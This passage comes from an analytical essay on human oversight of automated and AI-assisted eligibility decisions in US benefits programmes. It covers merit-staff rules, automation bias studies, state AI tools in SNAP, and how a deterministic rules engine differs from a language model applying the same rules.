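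Neither doctrine directly helps the invented household, because the law leaves no discretion over the income limit or what counts as income. An agency can still err by replacing the legal test with a cruder one. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), the Australian social security department refused unemployment benefit to Karen Green, who had just left school. Its manual treated school-leavers as ineligible until the summer holidays ended, because many went back to school. The High Court of Australia held that the department had to ask whether Green herself met the statutory conditions. A rules engine that counted every unexplained "travel" payment as income would have the same defect under SNAP rules, which forbid an agency to assume that a reimbursement exceeds the worker's expenses.

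### Answering for the result

*Goldberg v. Kelly* requires the decision maker to state the reasons and the evidence. In an earlier case, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the fees they could charge without hearing or reading the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it beforehand.

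The agents found this duty hard to enforce. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said the trial judge should not have let lawyers question the Secretary about how he reached his decision. An applicant in the United States will therefore seldom get to ask an official how long they spent on a file. The written reasons and the record are usually the only evidence that an official thought about the case.

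A statement about who is responsible for a decision may tell an applicant little, as Michigan's use of AI in SNAP cases shows. The state's tool, MiCARA, looks for possible errors before a case is approved. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, quotes a state spokesperson as saying that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". In three months the tool made 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Without that figure, neither the public nor the specialist who answers for the decision can tell how far to trust a flag. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works and asked whether the state went through the federal approval process, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions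 use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

The premise about accountability requires somebody to answer for each result, but it does not require a person to decide each case. A minister answers for thousands of decisions that officials make. A benefits director could similarly answer for a program that applies published rules, provided the agency could reconstruct and explain what the program did in a particular case.

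### Who may certify a SNAP household

SNAP's rule that only state employees hired on merit may certify households is an unusually specific version of the first premise. The idea is older than the programme. The Social Security Act of 1935 let states choose their own staff, and reports of political appointments and weeks of delay soon followed. As Ho and colleagues recount, President Franklin Roosevelt complained of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel", and Congress required merit hiring for unemployment insurance in 1939. It extended the requirement to food assistance in 1977.

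Federal officials have a practical reason for reserving eligibility decisions to authorised officials. USDA's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) reports that when states gave parts of certification to private contractors, cases passed through too many hands and many contractors did not know the programme well enough. This led to large financial losses and harmed households.

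The same guidance defines certification broadly to include interviewing the household, determining eligibility and benefit levels, and changing a case in ways that may affect either. A contractor may scan the invented household's pay slip or run a data match and leave a note for a caseworker. With federal approval, the contractor may also tell the household which documents are still missing. But only merit staff may decide that the file is complete, and a contractor may not enter anything in a field that could affect eligibility. The contractor therefore could not enter the $300 as income, even if a civil servant later approved or refused the case.

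USDA draws the line differently for software. The table sets out the main examples from USDA's automation memo of February 2025.

| Use | What the software does | Where merit staff come in |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, some renewals | Fills in the case and flags mismatches, to "prepare, but not certify" it | A worker reviews every case and certifies it |
| Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, periodic reports | Processes a report that shows no change | A worker takes incomplete reports and reports of changes |
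| Texas, deaths | Sends an adverse notice to a one-person household after a perfect match with death records | The memo mentions no review before the notice |
| AI and other tools that the memo does not list | Depends on the request | The state must explain the effect on their duties |

A state's request for prior approval to use AI must cover bias, privacy, security, access to the programme and the duties of merit staff. The state must also explain in the request how it will monitor accuracy once the system is running. If the plan conflicts with the SNAP statute itself, the state needs a demonstration waiver, which requires a robust evaluation and must not raise costs.

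The no-change bots are fairly easy to reconcile with the merit staff rule because a worker has already certified the household and the bot leaves that certification in place. The Texas bot is harder to explain because a death notice changes a case in a way that affects eligibility, and USDA reserves such changes to merit staff when people do the work. The most likely explanation is that a perfect match leaves nothing to judge. But a wrong death record can also match perfectly, in which case a living recipient has to notice the letter and respond.

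A 2023 study of bots in three states, which contractors carried out for USDA, concluded that a merit worker "must make the final decision on every case". Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation contains no such phrase. They also identify a possible loophole in the statute, which requires the "personnel" who certify households to be merit staff. A state could argue that software is not personnel, so the rule restricts which people may certify households but does not cover machines. That reading is consistent with the word "personnel", but it would defeat the purpose of the requirement, since a state could avoid it by removing all its civil servants.

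A final check by a person can also slow decisions. In the 2023 study, Connecticut's bot sorted renewals and prepared them for workers, yet the average time to a decision rose. Officials blamed poor training, which left workers distrustful of the bot and inclined to redo its work. Some workers thought its notes were written by a colleague who was avoiding work.

Unemployment insurance has a similar rule, though the guidance is less consistent. In 2021 the US Department of Labor reserved four tasks for merit staff: advising claimants on eligibility, analysing facts to make a determination, making the determination, and supervising staff who do this work. It also prohibited automated findings of fraud. But its 2012 handbook allows automated determinations on limited issues if the facts "lead to only one conclusion".

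During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a model trained on past claims to release payments that were on hold, and left doubtful claims to staff. Officials reported that the model cleared the backlog within a month and that they denied nobody because of it. State auditors still could not tell whether the tool complied with the merit staff rule, and they advised the agency to get written assurance from the Department of Labor. Limiting software to approvals protects applicants from wrongful denials, but it does not solve the legal problem, because an approval is also an eligibility decision.

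### What changed in 2025 and 2026

USDA does not appear to have replaced the automation memo by December 2026. The Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that issued it, became the Food and Nutrition Administration in June, according to the department. The larger changes concern who counts as merit staff.

NCDHHS's *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025), a letter from North Carolina's health department to its counties, describes a reversal in federal staffing policy. In June 2024 OPM, the federal personnel agency, limited states to using government employees in programmes that require merit systems. On 11 March 2025 it withdrew that limit and advised that the underlying statute does not specify whether employees or contractors do the work. States must still certify that they use a merit system, and they must follow any other law that requires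 a particular kind of staff.

OPM's change may make little difference to SNAP because SNAP has its own statutory requirement. In May 2026 USDA was still considering how the two fit together. By then North Carolina had told counties in a letter that someone hired on merit by one county could work for another through a contract agency and do the full range of SNAP eligibility work. The letter did not extend this to Medicaid.

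Congress may settle the question. The House of Representatives passed a farm bill by 224 votes to 200 on 30 April 2026, according to APHSA's *2026 Proposed Farm Bill* (2026). According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group that opposes the change, the bill would let contractors do work that the law now reserves to merit staff. It would prohibit financial conflicts of interest and explicit incentives to delay or deny benefits, but states would no longer have to report the use of contractors as a major change. House and Senate negotiators released an agreed version of the bill on 6 December. If the contractor provision becomes law, a state could hire one company to supply both the software that recommends a refusal and the worker who accepts it, unless the conflict-of-interest rules prevent this.

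### How well officials decide

The strongest objection to reserving decisions to officials is that their record is poor. Ho and colleagues compile the American figures on this, most of which come from the federal agencies that oversee these programmes.

The share of SNAP denials that USDA's reviews found improper rose from 34% in 2019 to 45% in 2023. These figures include procedural failures, so the share of refused households that were eligible may be lower. The Department of Labor audits 60 to 100 unemployment determinations in each state every quarter and scores them for fact-finding, application of the law and explanation. It considers a state's performance acceptable if 75% pass. From 2010 to 2019, states reached that level 52% of the time. New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania reached it less than 5% of the time.

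Eligibility decisions can be slow. In USDA's figures for 2023, Alaska processed only 39% of SNAP applications on time and the District of Columbia 48%. Alaska had 142 staff for this work and estimated that it needed nearly 200. Before the pandemic, states made about 90% of first unemployment payments within three weeks, according to Department of Labor data. That share fell to nearly 50% and did not rise above 80% again until 2023. Applicants often could not find out what was happening either. When the economists Oeindrila Dube, Sendhil Mullainathan and Devin Pope tested government phone lines in 2021, fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment agencies reached a person.

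The best evidence of inconsistency between examiners comes from federal disability insurance. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand, 2013) compared examiners who handled similar applications but approved them at different rates. It estimated that about 23% of applicants were marginal cases, whose initial outcome could depend on which examiner they got.

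These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that an official's signature protects applicants. They are weaker evidence that software would do better, because many of the offices were short of staff and used computer systems from the 1970s and 1980s. New adjudicators usually train for six to eight weeks but take much longer to become fully competent, and one California employee still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. More staff or simpler rules might also reduce errors.

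Comparisons with software are also difficult. Auditors projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% for Wisconsin's model, while 29% to 33% of the state's determinations failed the federal quality audit. Ho and colleagues treat the comparison as unclear because the audit also penalises poor explanations and the model handled only payments on hold.

### Evaluation as due process

Ho and colleagues conclude that the law requires human involvement at the wrong point. If a merit worker only has to make the final decision, the agency can comply by having the worker approve outputs they cannot explain. That worker is badly placed to notice a fault in the system's design. The article proposes that due process should require agencies to measure how well their decisions turn out.

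The legal argument starts from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set the current test for how much procedure a person is due. A court weighs the person's interest, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive them of it, the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot estimate that risk or tell whether a human check is a valuable safeguard or just a formality. Ho and colleagues infer that adopting an untested AI system for benefits probably violates due process.

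One argument is that individual lawsuits are a poor way to correct a whole system. Michigan's automated fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people claiming unemployment benefits. In the federal case that followed, the judges would not let the claimants sue as a group, and only four people remained. The appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune. Its opinion dealt largely with notices and appeals, and gave little attention to how the agency could have built a better system.

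An agency can fail without automation. Missouri's SNAP office denied people benefits for missing interviews that it lacked the staff to hold. In 2024 a federal judge ordered it to plan improvements and report monthly.

The article's example of better practice is the IRS's telephone help line for taxpayers. Government auditors began testing its answers in the 1970s, and in their first audit about 87% were correct. The IRS later built its own system of test calls, and by 2023 it reported 90.4% accuracy on tax law questions. When it tried software that guided staff through a call, early results suggested that accuracy had improved by 21%. The auditors objected that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused further money until the IRS had tested the software better.

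Under this approach, merit staff would spend less time on routine files. They would help design and test the software, audit samples of its decisions, and continue to handle complex cases and appeals. Agencies would also test the human process, because a duty to test only the AI would favour existing practice, however bad it is.

One reply is that a low error rate cannot supply legal authority. Ho and colleagues try to answer this by reinterpreting the Labor Department's phrase about facts that lead to only one conclusion. They argue that if staff make errors in 15% of cases with an AI tool and 25% without it, the facts lead to only one conclusion about which method is better. But the phrase in the department's handbook refers to the facts of a claimant's own case, and an error rate describes thousands of other cases. Congress or the department would do better to change the rule openly.

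Others argue that an agency owes the people affected by its decisions more than accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) defend human judgement in criminal justice because they think people who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. This argument fits benefits less well, because a caseworker with a secure salary may never need food assistance. A more practical version is that a household the agency wrongly refuses gains nothing from a low average error rate and needs reasons and a hearing. Ho and colleagues largely accept this, since they would keep human appeals and want evaluations to cover dignity and trust as well as accuracy.

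Evaluation also needs a correct answer for comparison. Reviewers can establish whether a travel payment was a reimbursement, but they cannot mark a discretionary decision wrong just because they would have made the other lawful choice. They can still check whether the official considered the applicant's circumstances.

The most serious difficulty is that these programmes already measure a great deal, often with little effect. In 2022 states sent the Department of Labor 874 plans to correct failings in unemployment insurance. USDA publishes the rate of improper SNAP denials but does not penalise states when it stays high. It does penalise them for payment errors, which are benefits set too high or too low. The national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025.

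That imbalance will soon matter more. According to *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* (Henderson, 2026), a 2025 law will require most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, although the December farm bill deal would delay this by two years. A state's payment error rate rises if a caseworker wrongly treats the $300 as a reimbursement and approves the household, but not if the caseworker wrongly treats it as income and refuses the household.

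## Whether officials depart from what the software says

Leaving a decision to an official helps applicants only if the official notices when the software is wrong. Researchers have studied this in job centres, on a child protection hotline, in laboratory experiments and in one American benefits agency. Few of these studies involve officials who receive a recommendation to approve or refuse a benefit, so most of the evidence comes from related work.

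### The Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research, explains the method. The software scored 24 pieces of information about each person, such as age, disability and time out of work, from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which gave access to very little help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that people had no right to appeal against their profile.

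The profile was supposed to be advice, with a clerk making the final decision. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100.

Many clerks probably rubber-stamped the tool's decisions, but trust in the tool can't be the whole explanation. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of job centre staff called it useless for their everyday work. HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how well staff could oversee it.

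Some clerks also adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person by choosing which answers to enter into the computer. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, sounded open but had 22 fixed answers, and picking a different one could change the profile. A count of overrides could miss this, because the file would show that the clerk had accepted the computer's result. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies in which child protection workers similarly altered what they entered to get around predictions they thought were wrong.

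Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government agreed to scrap it by December 2019.

### What a disagreement rate can show

Suppose the officials in three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to refuse an application and overrule 20 of them. All three offices have a disagreement rate of 2%, the same as the invented office whose official accepts 98 recommendations out of 100.

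| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations the official overrules | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct recommendations the official overrules | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Eligible households the office still refuses | 0 | 180 | 20 |

The official in Office A catches every error, the one in Office B misses nine out of ten, and the one in Office C catches none and also approves 20 households that don't qualify.

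The disagreement rate can't be used to tell these offices apart because it combines three quantities. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the official overrules (the catch rate), and *f* the share of correct ones that the official overrules. The disagreement rate is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. An office that only counts disagreements knows this total but not *e*, *c* or *f*. Of the three, *c* matters most to applicants.

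To estimate the catch rate, an office needs files whose right answer someone has established independently. It can have a second official decide a sample without seeing the recommendations, as long as the sample includes both files where the first official accepted the recommendation and files where they overruled it. It can also add closed files that carry deliberately wrong recommendations to a test batch. If an official catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 75%, though with so few files the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 86%.

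Another method is to have officials record their own answer before they see the recommendation. Suppose an official's first answer differs from the software's in 15 files out of 100, and the official then switches to the software's answer in 13 of them. The final disagreement rate is 2%, but the software changed 13 outcomes. The number of switches is better evidence than the disagreement rate of whether the output is a "principal basis" for the decisions, though it doesn't measure whether the switches were improvements.

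Officials may catch a smaller share of the software's errors as the software improves and errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find targets in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading benefit files is a different task, but an official who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has a similar reason to check less carefully.

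### Experiments with wrong outputs

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how staff responded to wrong outputs in real cases. The county's child protection hotline uses a model to score each report for risk, and a worker decides whether to send an investigator. For a time, the system showed wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

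This is the best evidence that officials can catch errors on the job. The workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could assess the case without the score. An official who sees only a "not eligible" label and a summary by the same software has much less information to check the label against.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct suggestions. The trial shows that training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong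 suggestions. But no group worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from seeing wrong suggestions and how much from missing correct ones.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

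Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as a lack of evidence for automation bias, which is right if the term means deferring to a machine more than to a person. It is less reassuring for applicants, because people may also accept a colleague's advice too readily, and an official who deferred too much to machines and colleagues equally would show no bias in this design.

The second experiment also tested for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher appeared to belong to an ethnic minority, whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families, many with a migrant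 background, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. An office with selective adherence could catch a good share of errors overall and still miss most of those that harm one group.

In a 2025 study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending choices with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because each biased recommendation may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only across many cases.

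*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the United States Military Academy are less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. It attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI, but people who choose a military career may differ from the public in other ways. *Computer Says No* (2021), a review of algorithms in organisations, cites evidence that people check recommendations more thoroughly when they feel accountable for the result and when the task puts less strain on them. A caseworker who signs every refusal has reason to feel accountable, but handling 400 files a day makes thorough checking less likely.

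### The Colorado trial

The most careful trial in a benefits agency measured something narrower than these experiments did. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested two language models with Colorado's unemployment insurance office. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them questions before deciding the claim. One model read the claim and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The other drafted questions about the topics the adjudicator chose, and the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to them.

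Neither model recommended whether to pay the claim. The trial therefore can't show whether adjudicators would reject a wrong recommendation about the outcome.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs, so no real claimant received the questions. Each adjudicator alternated between a week with the models and a week without them, starting with one or the other at random. Two adjudicators were meant to handle each claim with the models and two without, and together they produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency, mostly from its quality assurance team, then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing how each was produced.

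The models saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that chance could easily explain. In 750 comparisons, the reviewers did not significantly prefer drafts that adjudicators wrote with the models to drafts written without them. The models lengthened the questionnaires from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. The extra questions can help if they cover a missed issue, but they also give claimants more to answer. Adjudicators decided to ask follow-up questions in 87% of claims, with or without the models.

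All eight adjudicators still found the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Five rated the draft questions very good or excellent, though only half thought the tool saved time. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have adopted it.

A comparison with the agency's past work would also have favored the model. In 90 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the agency had originally sent 54% of the time, and preferred the originals 31% of the time. But they also preferred the questions the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators were volunteers who may have been better than average, and they had no backlog to clear. They may also have taken more care because they knew researchers would look at their work. Without the control group, the agency could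 have credited the model with an improvement that adjudicators achieved without it.

Magesh and colleagues found little sign that the adjudicators relied on the models too much. The adjudicators used the draft questions unedited only 22% of the time and almost never discarded a draft. The reviewers also preferred the edited drafts to the model's own. This is good evidence that experienced staff will improve a draft when they have time. It is weaker evidence that officials will overrule a recommendation to refuse a benefit, because rewording a question is easy and commits nobody to anything, whereas an official who rejects a "not eligible" recommendation takes responsibility for paying the benefit. An adjudicator could also improve every question and still miss an issue that the model left out.

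The tool may have helped weaker adjudicators most. Two participants said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their work without the tool had been worse than their colleagues', but using it closed the gap. If this held more widely, claimants' results would depend less on who handled the claim, but the finding rests on two people and would need a larger trial to test.

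### How the screen presents the result

An agency can change what its staff see and when they see it more easily than it can change how they think. Experiments on such changes mostly use volunteers and everyday tasks.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly varied whether a judge received a risk assessment before setting bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The judge already had the case file, so the assessment may have added little. The result comes from one judge, but it is a reason not to assume that a recommendation will help an official who already has the evidence.

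In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose replacements for the most carbohydrate-rich ingredient in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to click to get it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. This finding and the Colorado ratings suggest that agencies should not choose a screen by asking staff which one they like.

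*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) reports a similar experiment with language models. People had to click an extra button to see the model's answer, and were reminded how their own knowledge compared with the model's. They asked for the answer less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. Their behaviour also changed on topics without the button, so an office that adds a step like this to one type of case may affect how officials handle others.

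In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such wording helps only if the software expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. A label expressing high confidence that the $300 travel payment is income may stop the official from opening the employer's letter.

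Researchers do not appear to have directly compared "flag" with "deny" in benefit decisions. An office could easily test this by giving officials the same files with either "deny: income over limit" or "check: $300 travel payment, no receipt" and comparing their answers with the correct ones. The second wording should work better because it directs the official to the document that matters and doesn't suggest an answer.

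Flags create a different risk, though, because officials may read an unflagged file less carefully, assuming the software has checked it. If they miss a problem as a result, psychologists call it an omission error, whereas following a wrong recommendation is a commission error. A tool that flags only possible overpayments could make officials better at finding reasons to refuse people but worse at noticing wrongful refusals.

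### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require that involvement to be meaningful.

He objected first that the policies assume people can protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. In his reading, the "vast majority" of research shows that they can't do so reliably. His second objection follows from the first. Lawmakers who believe the human check works will allow algorithms they would otherwise reject, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who approved the result.

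The Allegheny study is the strongest evidence against the first objection because staff did respond to errors, whereas much of the other research uses untrained volunteers with nothing at stake. But the second objection can hold even if officials catch some errors. If the law is based on the assumption that reviewers catch nearly all of a system's mistakes, and they catch half, review still creates a false sense of security.

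Green would require an agency to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it. Ho and colleagues similarly propose treating evaluation as part of due process, but Green puts more emphasis on the period before launch. The Colorado trial shows that an agency can run such a test. The main weakness of testing beforehand, which the trial also shows, is that staff who have no backlog and know that researchers are watching may be more careful than they will be a year later. An agency would therefore have to repeat the test in ordinary working conditions.

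### What Michigan and Nevada publish

American states have started to use AI to find errors in food assistance cases without publishing evidence on whether officials depart from what the software says. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems "untested". Michigan and Nevada have disclosed the most about what their tools find.

Michigan's MiCARA combines AI with fixed indicators. Michigan Public reports that the $150,000 in potential errors came from about 1,500 of the 17,500 cases MiCARA reviewed. That is roughly $100 a case, whereas Blake's shorter account would suggest $9 or less. Neither figure shows how many of the potential errors were real.

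David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool lets the department target the cases "most likely for fraud", according to the news site Michigan Advance. Payment errors are mostly honest mistakes by claimants or staff. A worker who believes a flag means probable fraud may be too suspicious of a household that is only missing a receipt.

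In *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter to the department, the ACLU of Michigan requested documents about false or unreliable outputs, error rates for applicants with limited English, and the rules for reviewing flags. It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and how many of the cases the tool read ended in approval, denial or a new calculation.

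Nevada uses SAS software to score SNAP cases every month by their likelihood of error and the amount of money involved. Staff then investigate the highest-scoring cases. Nevada has spent about $1 million on the system and faced a possible federal penalty of $52 million if its error rate stayed above the new threshold.

| | Michigan's MiCARA | Nevada's risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool runs | Before a worker approves the case | Monthly, after the benefit decision |
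| What the tool has found | Over $150,000 in potential errors, in about 1,500 reads | $130,000 in monthly overpayments, from the first two months |
| Wrong flags | Not disclosed | No figure in the SAS announcement |
| Wrongful denials | No figure | The state says there have been none |
| Who decides, according to the state | The eligibility specialist | A caseworker, with help from the tool |

Nevada's statement that nobody has wrongly lost benefits is more specific than anything Michigan has offered. To support it, the state would need to recheck the cases in which staff reduced or ended benefits after a high score, but the SAS announcement describes no such check. The announcement also gives no figure for underpayments, even though these are also payment errors and SAS promises that families will get the full amount they qualify for.

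Both states could publish more numbers without revealing how the tools work: how many cases the software flagged, how many flags staff confirmed, and how many households received higher benefits, lower benefits or none as a result. These counts would still be incomplete, because a worker who accepts a wrong flag will record it as confirmed. To find the errors these counts miss, someone who can't see the flags would have to decide a sample of the same cases again, including some the tool didn't flag.

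Michigan's auditor reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings from MiDAS, the state's unemployment system, but only after they had caused harm. The auditor found that 93% did not involve fraud.

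## How a deterministic rule differs from a model applying the same rule

An agency that doubts its officials will catch a model's errors can use a fixed rule to make the decision instead. A rules engine applies the same steps to every file, so it repeats any legal mistake in those steps.

### Four properties of a rule

A deterministic rule assigns exactly one result to every combination of facts that somebody can enter, so the same facts always produce the same result. It reaches that result through written steps that a person can follow. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that an auditor can therefore reconstruct a decision from the rules and the inputs alone. This works only if the agency has kept the inputs and the version of the rules that applied at the time.

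People who call such rules reliable may mean any of four properties:

- **Repeatability:** the same inputs always give the same result.
- **Traceability:** a person can follow each step from the inputs to the result.
- **Readability before use:** people can read the rule, and work out what it will do, before it decides any case.
- **Legal correctness:** the result is the one the law requires. If *L*(*x*) is that result, then *f*(*x*) = *L*(*x*) for every possible *x*.

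A deterministic rule is repeatable and traceable by definition. People can read it before use only if the agency lets them see it. Legal correctness doesn't follow from these three properties, because they describe *f*, not *L*. Suppose a programmer types the invented benefit's gross income limit as $2,090 instead of $2,900. The program will refuse a household of three with wages of $2,500 every time, even though the household qualifies in law. An auditor can trace the refusal to a single comparison, and anyone who opens the file can read the number.

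A language model's answers usually aren't repeatable, because it chooses its words partly at random. Settings that remove most of the randomness make the answers more repeatable, but they still can't be traced, because the model computes them from billions of numbers and the reasons it writes may not match that computation. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a study of start-up founders, avoids these problems by having a model write rules once, as ordinary code, which a computer then applies to every founder without the model. The same rule gives the same output on each run, and a researcher who sees an odd result can inspect the code and correct it.

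### The household's income test as a program

The income test for the invented benefit fits in a few lines:

```
read wages, travel_payment, travel_category

if travel_category = "income"
    gross = wages + travel_payment
if travel_category = "reimbursement"
    gross = wages

net = gross - 20% of gross

if gross > 2900 or net > 2250
    result = "does not qualify"
otherwise
    result = "qualifies"
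```

The deduction is 20% of gross income because everything this household receives comes from work. The wages are $2,700 and the travel payment is $300, so only the category is undecided.

| | "Reimbursement" | "Income" |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| Deduction | $540 | $600 |
| Net income | $2,160 | $2,400 |
| Result | Qualifies | Does not qualify |

Anyone who reads the program can also find a problem that isn't obvious from the two limits. For a household with only earnings, net income is 80% of gross income, so it exceeds the $2,250 limit when gross income exceeds $2,812.50. This household can therefore add only $112.50 to its gross income before reaching the net limit. Suppose the worker spent $150 of the $300 on travel, and the invented benefit follows SNAP in counting the excess as income. Gross income is then $2,850, which is within the gross limit, but net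 income is $2,280, which is over the net limit. The program can't produce this result because its designer provided two categories where the law requires an amount.

The program does not determine what the $300 was for. If a language model reads the pay slip and enters "income", the program calculates correctly and refuses the household, but if the model enters "reimbursement", the program approves the household. When nobody checks the entry, the model's reading decides the case, although a fixed rule does the arithmetic.

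In the notation above, let *m*(*d*) be the model's reading of the documents *d*, so the household's result is *f*(*m*(*d*)). The function *f* is deterministic, but the whole procedure is only as repeatable as *m*. If the model classifies the same pay slip as income on Monday and as a reimbursement on Tuesday, the household will get opposite results even though the rule hasn't changed. The agency could still accurately state that a published rule decides every application.

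Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, reproduce a real dispute of this kind from San Diego County. In 2020 the county moved to end a man's food assistance. His monthly wages of $728.11 were under the $1,354 gross limit for one person, but $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits raised his total to $2,678.41. He didn't dispute the amounts, but testified that someone had told him the benefits would not count. He lost because the regulations list unemployment compensation as income, whereas the word "travel" on the invented household's pay slip doesn't settle how to classify that payment.

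An agency can find the cases where classification matters by running the program once with each possible category. If every run gives the same result, a wrong classification does not change the decision. If the results differ, somebody should look at the documents.

### Exceptions to exceptions

The household's test has no exceptions, but eligibility law has many, and some of them have exceptions of their own. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared eight language models with a rules engine on 225 scenarios built around such rules. Two of the four tests covered the British citizenship requirements on knowledge of life in the UK and knowledge of English. The other two used a fictional law on certifying spacecraft crews and a fictional insurance policy for construction projects. Each model received the text of the rules, along with the facts of a case sorted into labelled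 fields, and answered whether the applicant was eligible or the claim was covered.

The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. A rules engine can treat this as three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

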